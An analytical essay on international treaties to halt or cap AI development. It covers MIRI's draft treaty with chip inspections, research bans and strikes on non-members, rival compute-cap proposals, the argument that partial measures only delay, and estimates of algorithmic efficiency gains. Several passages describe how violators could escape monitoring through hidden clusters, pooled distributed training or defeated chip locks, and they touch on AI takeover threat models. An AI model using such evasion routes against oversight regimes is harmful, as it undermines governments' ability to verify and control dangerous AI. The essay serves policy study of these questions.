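Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Factories that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also cap yearly output so that no country could stockpile chips for a later breach. At the declared sites, inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the owners had described them truthfully. They might also require the cables between chips to be too slow for training. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the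 owner would have to turn them off.

Because the chips keep working, a government that expelled the inspectors from a large data centre could repeat the Grok 4 training run within months. If countries had instead dismantled their chips and factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure it needed. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI and are optimistic about inspection and enforcement.

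The United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory, which is a serious weakness in the treaty's enforcement. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty, and the council decides by consensus. If it calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. The treaty on the book's website instead has a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote, though the United States and China might be less willing to join on those terms. Scher and colleagues rely on other sources of information to make up for the veto. American and Chinese intelligence services would each check compliance independently, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

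### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on chips does not stop algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. If research on algorithms continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be practical and consider it morally undesirable.

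A single discovery might not give the warning that steady progress would. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The drafters also worry about approaches to AI that do not use today's kind of neural network and might need so few AI chips that chip inspectors would have no way to notice them.

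The draft therefore restricts research on better or more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The agency would allow some of this work under supervision and ban the rest. Nobody in a member country could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

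A ban on AI research has some precedent in the United States, where the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The legal basis for this rule is uncertain. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would face the same question and affect far more people who already know the subject.

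Scher and colleagues still think the number of people is manageable. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might do banned research.

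The drafters concede that a state could abuse such powers, but they argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument depends on superintelligence being close. If it is still far off, researchers would live under surveillance for decades to guard against a danger that had not yet arisen.

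### Whether anyone could verify a ban on research

In June 2026, Scher listed 28 possible methods for detecting banned research, though five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, are ways to prevent violations. The rest include whistleblower rewards, search warrants, software that reads a company's code for signs of banned research, and lie detectors, whose reliability scientists have not established. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best means of finding secret projects. As a model for rewards, he points to the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

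Small experiments would be very hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 came from work that used less computing capacity than eight H100s. Researchers could have developed these innovations on legal, unsupervised hardware even under the stricter limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

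But a method that looks promising on a few chips often fails at a larger scale, and some of the most valuable innovations are fully effective only in large training runs. A secret group would need many more chips to find out which of its ideas work, and most large clusters would be supervised. Inspectors could review the code there for unfamiliar methods, which would make a secret discovery hard to use even if nobody had noticed the research behind it.

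A ban would also discourage frontier research simply by being law, because most researchers and investors want to work in or fund a legal business. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on this research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

All these calculations change if AI systems do the research. The November 2025 draft allows people to run existing models freely, on the assumption that these models could not contribute much to creating superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any human experts who could be interviewed or persuaded to talk. For this reason, Scher regards hidden data centres as the hardest problem.

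Governments could respond by monitoring what people ask models to do, or by allowing chips to run only approved models. Either measure would be much more intrusive than a limit on training, and neither would affect a hidden data centre. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban on research. His findings suggest that countries could slow research considerably but not stop it, and that a ban would be much more effective if it began before AI systems could do the research themselves.

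### An earlier treaty and a looser cap

The ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is older than MIRI's draft. Miotti (2023) proposed it as a "Moratorium Threshold" in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Developers of models trained with between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have had to show that they followed safeguards, such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous abilities.

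Miotti's treaty is stricter than MIRI's in one respect, because it bans both companies and armies from possessing or using models above the ceiling, as well as from training them. It would have ended the use of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March after training it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. MIRI's treaty lets people keep such models, which makes it easier to accept and, where the weights are already public, far easier to enforce.

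Miotti's treaty has weaker enforcement. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips, refer suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, and negotiate later about an international agency to check compliance. The treaty would leave research unrestricted, but its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, expecting to lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. The new agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and use superintelligence safely.

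Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on all the computation that goes into a model's output in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. This is a thousand times MIRI's ceiling and twice the size of the Grok 4 training run. He would also limit the speed at which models run to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. Operators would have to report models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second.

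The limit on running speed restricts the use of extra chips, or of many connected copies, to get better results from a finished model, which a training cap alone would allow. Aguirre thinks the two caps together could probably prevent a runaway process leading to superintelligence, though they might still allow some dangerous systems.

Aguirre would enforce the caps mainly through the chips themselves. Each chip could be set to connect only to chips on a list, which would limit the size of clusters. It could also stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence. He writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls, and that only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate.

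MIRI's drafters disagree. They think a competent state could probably defeat the security features of current chips, and that it would take two to five more years of development before anyone could rely on such features against that kind of opponent. Until then, they want inspectors on site. Both views may be right, because security features that stop a company might not stop an intelligence service, but the drafters' standard is more relevant to a treaty between rival powers.

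Aguirre does not expect his caps to prevent human-level AI unless governments set them quite low. He relies on liability law for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would be responsible for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers of systems that lack one of these properties could claim a milder standard. The threat of lawsuits might deter a company that expects to survive its mistakes, but liability law offers no remedy if a catastrophe destroys the courts.

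| Proposal | What it permits | Who enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Use of existing models; free training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP; approved training up to 10<sup>24</sup> | The United States and China, through a joint council, inspectors and their own intelligence services | No fixed date; possibly after years of proven success in making AI safe |
| Miotti | Models below 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP without treaty controls; models up to 10<sup>24</sup> with safeguards | Each government, and later an international agency | When the agency has compelling evidence that it can build superintelligence safely |
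| Keep the Future Human | Models up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that run at up to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | Countries that host AI systems, with the help of locks in the chips | No fixed date; governments can adjust the caps |

MIRI's drafters set no end date for the pause because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but think it might not be enough. They also doubt that a short pause would suffice even if AI systems did the safety research, since people would first have to trust or control those systems.

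### Countries that stay outside

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and Scher and colleagues agree that theirs would fail if it stopped only cautious developers. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up with the frontier in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but could not restrain anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

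They expect most countries to join, partly because governments will come to fear superintelligence and partly because the treaty would make membership useful. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members could buy neither chips nor the machines that make them. If that did not persuade a country to join, members could also stop it from renting chips abroad or using AI models over the internet.

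Taiwan needs a special arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign as a state alongside China. The drafters point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, yet considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. International inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an agreement with the United States. Taiwan could accept inspections of its chip factories in a similar way.

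An embargo would work slowly against a country that already owns chips. A non-member with a cluster of 40,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 per cent of the stock outside the United States and China at the end of 2025, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about eight and a half months. The embargo would become more effective over time, because AI chips usually last only a few years and the non-member could not replace them.

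The draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" against a country that still tries to build superintelligence. They would normally start with sanctions, travel bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was doing, spare civilians where practical, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The drafters' precedents include Stuxnet, the computer program that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

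Scher and colleagues base the threat of strikes against non-members on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such actions, but a non-member would have made no such promise and could treat a strike as an act of war. The threat is credible against a small country but much less so against a nuclear power such as Russia, where the coalition would depend on persuading the government to join or cutting off its supply of chips.

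Under the draft, a member can also withdraw by giving 12 months' notice, during which it must surrender or destroy its clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The drafters admit that holding a country to such terms is hard. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The terms would be hardest to enforce against the United States or China, since each is the main enforcer against the other. The drafters mention stronger safeguards that governments could add, such as giving each of the two a way to permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries that could seize them.

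## The argument that partial measures only delay

People who want a full ban usually grant that a training cap or an export control would slow AI development. Their objection is that it would do nothing more. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. With today's methods, training a model that could disempower humanity would take some large amount of computation.
2. That amount falls every year, because researchers find more efficient methods.
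3. Every partial measure leaves somebody free to carry out some smaller amount of computation.
4. The free amount does not shrink as fast as the amount a dangerous model needs.
5. Somebody who is able to build such a model will build it.

If all five claims are true, the two amounts eventually meet, and the measure has only delayed the danger. Many people add that the time gained is worth little, but this does not follow from the five claims.

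### Six routes by which the danger returns

If a measure covers only some countries, companies, investors and researchers can move abroad, or a foreign rival that was already close can carry on. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

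Whether the rival carries on depends on what its government believes. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the other does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the other country is racing, you have a reason to race too. If it is going slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the extra power may not be worth that. It can therefore be stable for both countries to race or for both to go slowly. This weakens the claim that somebody will always build the model, at least for two governments that fear the result. But Carlsmith points out that an actor who does not believe in the danger would race whatever the others did, and over a long enough period one such actor with enough chips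 would be sufficient for the model to be built.

People can get around a rule that covers only the best chips, or only large clusters, by buying more of the weaker chips or linking many small legal clusters over the internet, as far as distributed training allows. Repeating the Grok 4 training run in a year would take roughly 2,500 clusters of 16 H100s each. A private group could hardly organise that in secret, though a government might. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent opponent might disguise that traffic.

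The existing stock of chips offers a third route. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A party that held 4 per cent of those unaccounted-for chips in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a year. Chips fail over time, but if half of them failed every three years while training became three times as efficient every year, the effective computing power of the surviving chips would still grow 2.4-fold each year.

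If a measure exempts inference, owners can keep very large fleets of chips and let their models compute for longer. Many copies of a model that is good at AI research could also discover better algorithms without a large training run. *The Closing Window* notes, however, that reaching dangerous abilities this way may take enough chips to require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

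If research is left unrestricted, algorithms improve and training takes less compute. Foreign rivals, owners of hidden chips and operators of pooled networks can then get around the restrictions more easily, because they can do more with the same chips. Finally, if a restriction expires, developers can jump ahead using the chips and methods that have built up in the meantime.

### How long a permitted cluster needs to catch up

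A short formula gives the length of the delay when research continues. Let F be the size of a forbidden training run in FLOP, P the size of the largest run that somebody can still carry out, and g the yearly training efficiency gain. After t years, matching the forbidden run takes only F / g<sup>t</sup> FLOP. The permitted run catches up when this equals P:

t = ln(F / P) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 40 per cent of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unsupervised perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 2,500 times as much. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of the yearly efficiency gain that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The table gives the number of years at both ends of that range and at two rates in between.

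| Permitted computation | Forbidden run | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s for a year | Grok 4 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 8 H100s for a year | Grok 4 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| One run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Grok 4 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 H100s for a year | 100 times Grok 4 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

These are the times until the run could start, and the clusters would need another year to finish it. Carlsmith gets similar results using an estimate that the necessary computation halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, a rogue actor with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

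The efficiency rate affects the delay much more than the exact limit does. Halving the permitted cluster from 16 chips to eight adds almost eight months at the slowest rate in the table and two months at the fastest, while moving from the slowest rate to the fastest shortens the delay by more than five years. The delay also depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. Grok 4's training run is only a yardstick for this, since that model has not disempowered anyone. Each further factor of ten in the computation needed adds about two years at an efficiency rate of 3 times a year, and about seven months at 60 times a year.

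The formula assumes that efficiency gains found on large clusters carry over to small ones, but some may not. If only half of the gain carried over, on a logarithmic scale, the 7.1 years would become 14.2. Memory could also be a limit. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes in total, which at 16 bytes per weight is enough to train a model with 80 billion weights, before counting intermediate results. The owner would need either a method that fits the forbidden abilities into a model of that size or to move data in and out of slower memory.

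Regulators could also lower the limit as algorithms improve, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. This answers the claim that the free amount shrinks too slowly, but only temporarily. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half to keep the original safety margin. One to two years later, it would fall to the level of an ordinary gaming PC. If efficiency grew 60 times a year, the limit would reach a single chip in eight months.

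### The same test for a supply ban

A supply ban stops new chips but leaves research free, so it too loses force as algorithms improve. Suppose that the computation in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year and that efficiency triples. The product, which measures what a run can achieve, then grows fifteenfold. If the ban froze the size of training runs, the product would still triple every year. On a logarithmic scale, the remaining growth is

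ln(3) / ln(15) ≈ 0.41

or 41 per cent of the former rate. Progress that used to take a year would take about two and a half. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, 53 per cent of the former growth would remain, and at sixtyfold 72 per cent. By the standard of the delay argument, then, a ban on chips alone also only delays.

Even this calculation overstates the ban's effect, because training runs would keep growing after production stopped. Grok 4 used a small fraction of the world's chips, and laboratories could try to pool more. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in a year, some 500 times the Grok 4 run. (Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's chip-hours implies a higher speed, which would raise the figure to about 700 times.) A laboratory that gathered a tenth of these chips could enlarge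 its training runs fivefold each year for almost two and a half years.

Gathering two million chips would be difficult, because their owners earn money from them. A ban would raise the price of every chip, making pooling more expensive but also encouraging owners to sell. A government could requisition chips or merge its leading laboratories, and Carlsmith worries that international restraint tends to push AI development into a single project. A training cap would block runs above its limit even on pooled chips, whoever owned them. The supply ban would in turn make the cap easier to enforce by keeping the number of chips that inspectors must watch from growing.

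In the formula, the delay is permanent only if g falls to 1, which means that efficiency stops improving. No restriction on hardware does that by itself. The claim that partial measures "only" delay therefore applies to nearly every proposal, including most versions of a full ban. The proposals differ in how long the delay would last.

### Whether efficiency research would slow down

Researchers need chips for their experiments, so a limit on computing power might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the limit. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on the 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated how many FLOP the original experiments took and how fast the hardware was. Limiting each project to the total computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled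 out only about half of the innovations, the same share that Scher cites for a limit of eight H100s.

Some of the ideas that needed the least computation were among the most important. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which 16 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform in less than two hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result, though testing them can require many chips for a short time. Tests of one of the nine, a method called ZeRO for spreading a model across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

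The computation needed for the experiments has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year, excluding experiments that needed a negligible amount. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and caps at those levels might then slow research. Barnett still concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

The count has biases in both directions. Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at large scale, so an innovation takes more compute than the count shows. But researchers who were short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. They might also look for innovations that suit small clusters, which are the ones that would undermine a cap. Barnett covered only pre-training, the first long training run, and only models whose developers had published their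 methods.

A supply ban would slow research less than a low cap on cluster size, because laboratories would keep the chips they have. Legal limits on research could have a larger effect. If such limits left 10 per cent of the present research effort, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion, the 7.1 years in the table would become 71. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since a smaller field would duplicate less work. Carlsmith also expects progress to slow if fewer people and chips are used for research, but warns that AI systems that automate the research could speed it up beyond anything seen so far.

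### How the option of a ban could disappear

A delay is most useful if governments can still act when it ends. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines how they could lose that ability. It takes MIRI's draft treaty as its model of restraint and describes 15 pathways, in four groups, by which such a regime could become too costly or impossible. It rates each pathway by how easily governments could reverse it.

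| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Limits on training | | Distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms improve; new kinds of AI or heavier inference bypass the limit |
| Dangerous models | | | Somebody trains one, releases it, or lets one loose that can run without human help |
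| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats against violators lack credibility | Society comes to depend on AI; international relations change | |

The pathways reinforce one another. For example, better algorithms make smaller clusters matter, so untracked ones become a bigger problem. Advances in knowledge and the creation of dangerous models are the hardest to undo, while several of the political obstacles could disappear if people changed their minds.

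Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" to cover models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A regime that allows any of these may already have lost the option of later restraint, even if the model seems harmless when used as intended.

Governments can restrain training much more easily than inference. Before a dangerous model is trained, inspectors need to watch a limited number of very large sites. Once it exists, they need to watch every cluster that could run a copy, including clusters of only a few chips.

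Deleting the model would not solve the problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions. Even if a developer destroyed every copy, other countries could not confirm it, and the developer would be better placed than any outside thief to keep one. Barnett therefore argues that training such a model should at least trigger monitoring of the developer's inference.

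A training limit may look effective for years and then fail permanently after one violation, because the resulting model is easy to copy. This is a sharper version of the delay argument than one based on gradual erosion. But the risk of permanent failure is also a reason to adopt a partial measure early, since a training cap that holds until governments agree on something stronger preserves an option they could not recover once such a model had spread.

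### Breakout time and low limits

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments could respond if it broke the terms. The same aim favours limiting AI models to capabilities far below the dangerous level. If the most capable permitted model is only slightly weaker than a dangerous one, a violator may build the dangerous one before anyone notices the breach and agrees on a response.

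AI development may also speed up near the end, because better models make AI research faster. The scenario in Gan's second paper starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the same number of chips, research at the end is ten times as fast as at the start. With no new chips, a party that began halfway along this capability scale would need only 24 per cent of the total time to reach the end, and one that began 80 per cent of the way along would need 6.5 per cent, or about ten weeks if the whole scale took three years. The factor of ten reflects forecasters' judgements, but with any acceleration, the share of time left would be smaller than the share of the scale left.

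A low limit gives more breakout time but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of declared chips, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden chips. They ask at what size each task becomes unworkable and conclude that finding hidden chips fails first.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has large water-cooling equipment that would look odd on a building of its size. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. If the owner is trying to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed clusters of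 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They caution that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The delay that a treaty provides depends much more on the largest cluster a government could hide than on the 16 chips the treaty would leave in private hands. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, could perform about 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, about a quarter of the computation used to train Grok 4. If efficiency tripled every year, the cluster could start a year-long run to match Grok 4 after 15 months. For a model that needs 100 times as much computation as Grok 4, the wait would be about five and a half years.

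### Hardware overhang

Hardware overhang is the risk that progress held back by a pause happens all at once when the pause ends. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrates it with a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that then ends completely. Chips improve during the ban, so developers can afford far larger training runs on the day it ends. Very rapid change follows, perhaps too rapid for anyone to test each model before the next one appears. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* proposes measuring the effect by how many factors of ten the leading laboratories could quickly increase their training computation if the rules allowed it.

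An overhang might also let more organisations develop advanced AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that cheap, powerful hardware could let small teams build superintelligence, whereas expensive hardware would restrict it to a few visible and well-funded ones.

Some people concerned about AI risk used to want developers to move as fast as possible rather than pause, so that the best models would always need most of the world's hardware and progress would come in small steps. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls this suicidal because small steps would still lead to a system that nobody is close to knowing how to align.

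People disagree about how large the jump would be. Heninger looked for examples of overhang in other technologies and found none. A reader of AI Impacts, which also published the essay, objected that progress in most fields depends on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce investment in chips, factories and research, and that fewer people would enter the field, so developers would still face shortages when the pause ended. A commenter replied that chip companies would keep releasing better products, and guessed that a given investment would buy 64 times as much computing power after three years.

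The size of the jump after a pause depends on what the pause covers. If it stops only frontier training, and the computing power of new chips keeps doubling every nine months, there will be about 16 times as much after three years. If efficiency also triples every year, the available jump is 16 × 27, or 432 times. A drop in investment would make it smaller, but demand for inference would probably sustain chip production. Banning chip supply during the pause would remove the factor of 16, leaving a jump of 27 times, and restrictions on research would reduce that too.

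A supply ban therefore avoids hardware overhang in the strict sense, because unused capacity cannot build up if nobody makes it. Factories could start making AI chips again once the ban ended, but the stock would grow only gradually from its old level, since each new chip would take time to produce and install. Any improvements made to algorithms during the ban would remain.

Even a large overhang is dangerous only if the restrictions end all at once. In the discussion under the forum post *AI pause will likely backfire*, a defender of international limits agreed that removing every limit after a temporary stop would make a sudden leap more likely. Raising the limit gradually would reduce that risk. In Gan's model, compute quadruples each year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the freed chips for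 safety research. A commercial laboratory would have little reason to do this unless a rule required it.

### What the delay is worth

In Gan's second model, time has no value in itself. Existing AI systems carry some danger for every month they are in use, and each advance to a stronger system carries a separate danger. A pause stops the advances but not the monthly danger, so a pause in which nobody learns anything only prolongs the exposure. Slowing down without learning is no better, because it spreads the same advances over more months.

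Delay could greatly reduce the total risk if safety research works. Gan's scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If a regulator wanted to keep the danger to roughly 1 per cent a month, safety knowledge would have to reduce the danger by a factor of 57 by the end of development. This would take at least 17 months with all of a laboratory's chips on safety research. A laboratory that studies safety first and then resumes development could bring the total risk down to 8 per cent, with research somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes. However, nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these figures show only how much the risk depends on it.

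Carlsmith weighs the harm of waiting against the benefit, assuming that safe superintelligence would prevent all ordinary deaths and all other threats to civilisation. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1 per cent. Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. Carlsmith thinks this is easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today and uses a higher death rate. Carlsmith reports that Bostrom's analysis supports waiting at most a few years once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

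How long a delay must last also depends on how people use the time. If AI systems can safely do most of the safety research, a few years might achieve a lot, so someone who expects quick results from automated research could consider a training cap that lasts four years a success. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people of present intelligence can solve the problem, and would first enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop the methods before the enhanced people could do the work. A hardware limit like those in the table would last that long only if efficiency improved slowly and a dangerous model needed far more computation than Grok 4, so restrictions on research are essential for anyone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

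Using a pause to make progress on safety can also shorten the pause. If countries want to approve safe new models during a pause, their inspectors must examine how developers built them. An inspector could pass the methods to a rival government, which might use them in a secret project. Carlsmith sees this as a serious obstacle to cooperation between the United States and China. A treaty that halts all AI development avoids this problem but makes less progress on safety.

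Delay might also give political support time to grow. Governments that refuse intrusive inspections today may accept them once AI has visibly changed the economy or caused a serious accident, and Carlsmith thinks people dismiss strong international measures too quickly because they judge them by the present political climate. That helps only if the measures are still feasible by then. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends steps well short of a halt. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections, and pay for research on monitoring. The option may disappear without clear warning, which is a reason to begin early.

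The opposing worry is that small steps use up the time or support that larger ones need. Delay can make a halt more difficult, because a halt becomes more disruptive as more people rely on AI at work and at home, and AI companies can lobby harder against it as they grow richer. A government that has passed a modest law may also think it has dealt with the problem. Carlsmith adds that a badly designed restriction could provoke a backlash or turn AI safety into a partisan issue without making anybody safer.

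How far this worry applies to a measure depends on how well the measure prepares for a later treaty. A chip register costs little, does not prevent anyone from using AI, and would save inspectors months of searching if a treaty followed. A six-month pause on frontier training that left chip factories running would prepare less well. It would cost companies a lot and draw strong opposition, and if computing power kept doubling every nine months, there would be about 1.6 times as much of it to find and monitor when the pause ended.

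## How fast training gets cheaper in computation

Estimates differ on how fast better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. An owner of 16 unsupervised H100s would have to wait seven years to match Grok 4 at the slowest rate and two years at the fastest.

To estimate the rate, researchers need each model's release date, the number of FLOP used to train it and a measure of its capability. Only the date is easy to get. Companies rarely publish training FLOP, and most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, become too easy within a few years.

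### The main estimates

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several co-authors made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They examined hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the pre-training computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of almost three each year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Ho, stresses how uncertain this figure is and gives it a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The 2024 calculation also assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. If the laboratories with the most chips also have the best methods, the estimate is too low, because the calculation attributes some of the gains from methods to chips. The estimate is too high if laboratories with few chips compensate with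 better methods. Parker Whitfill of MIT raised this criticism, and Ho concedes that it could mean progress was up to nine times slower than the 2024 figure.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a yardstick that covers a longer period than any single benchmark. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then fitted one number for each model's capability and one for each benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. They related capability to training computation as follows:

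C = k · ln(F) + b

Here C is the model's capability and F is its training FLOP. The slope k gives the benefit of more computation, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

g = e<sup>Δb/k</sup>

With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, g is about 6. The estimate of k is weak because Ho and colleagues could base it on only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama family. The Llama 2 models alone give a 4-fold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a 20-fold gain. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9-fold.

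They also estimated that if training runs stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the best models in practice. Slightly more than half of the progress would therefore remain, but their range for the estimate is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

Aaron Scher of MIRI used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. For each of several capability levels, Scher took the first model to reach the level and every later model that reached it with less training computation than any before, and fitted a line to their computation over time. The capability scores came from the firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks, and the computation figures came mostly from Epoch AI. The computation needed to reach a given level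 fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data.

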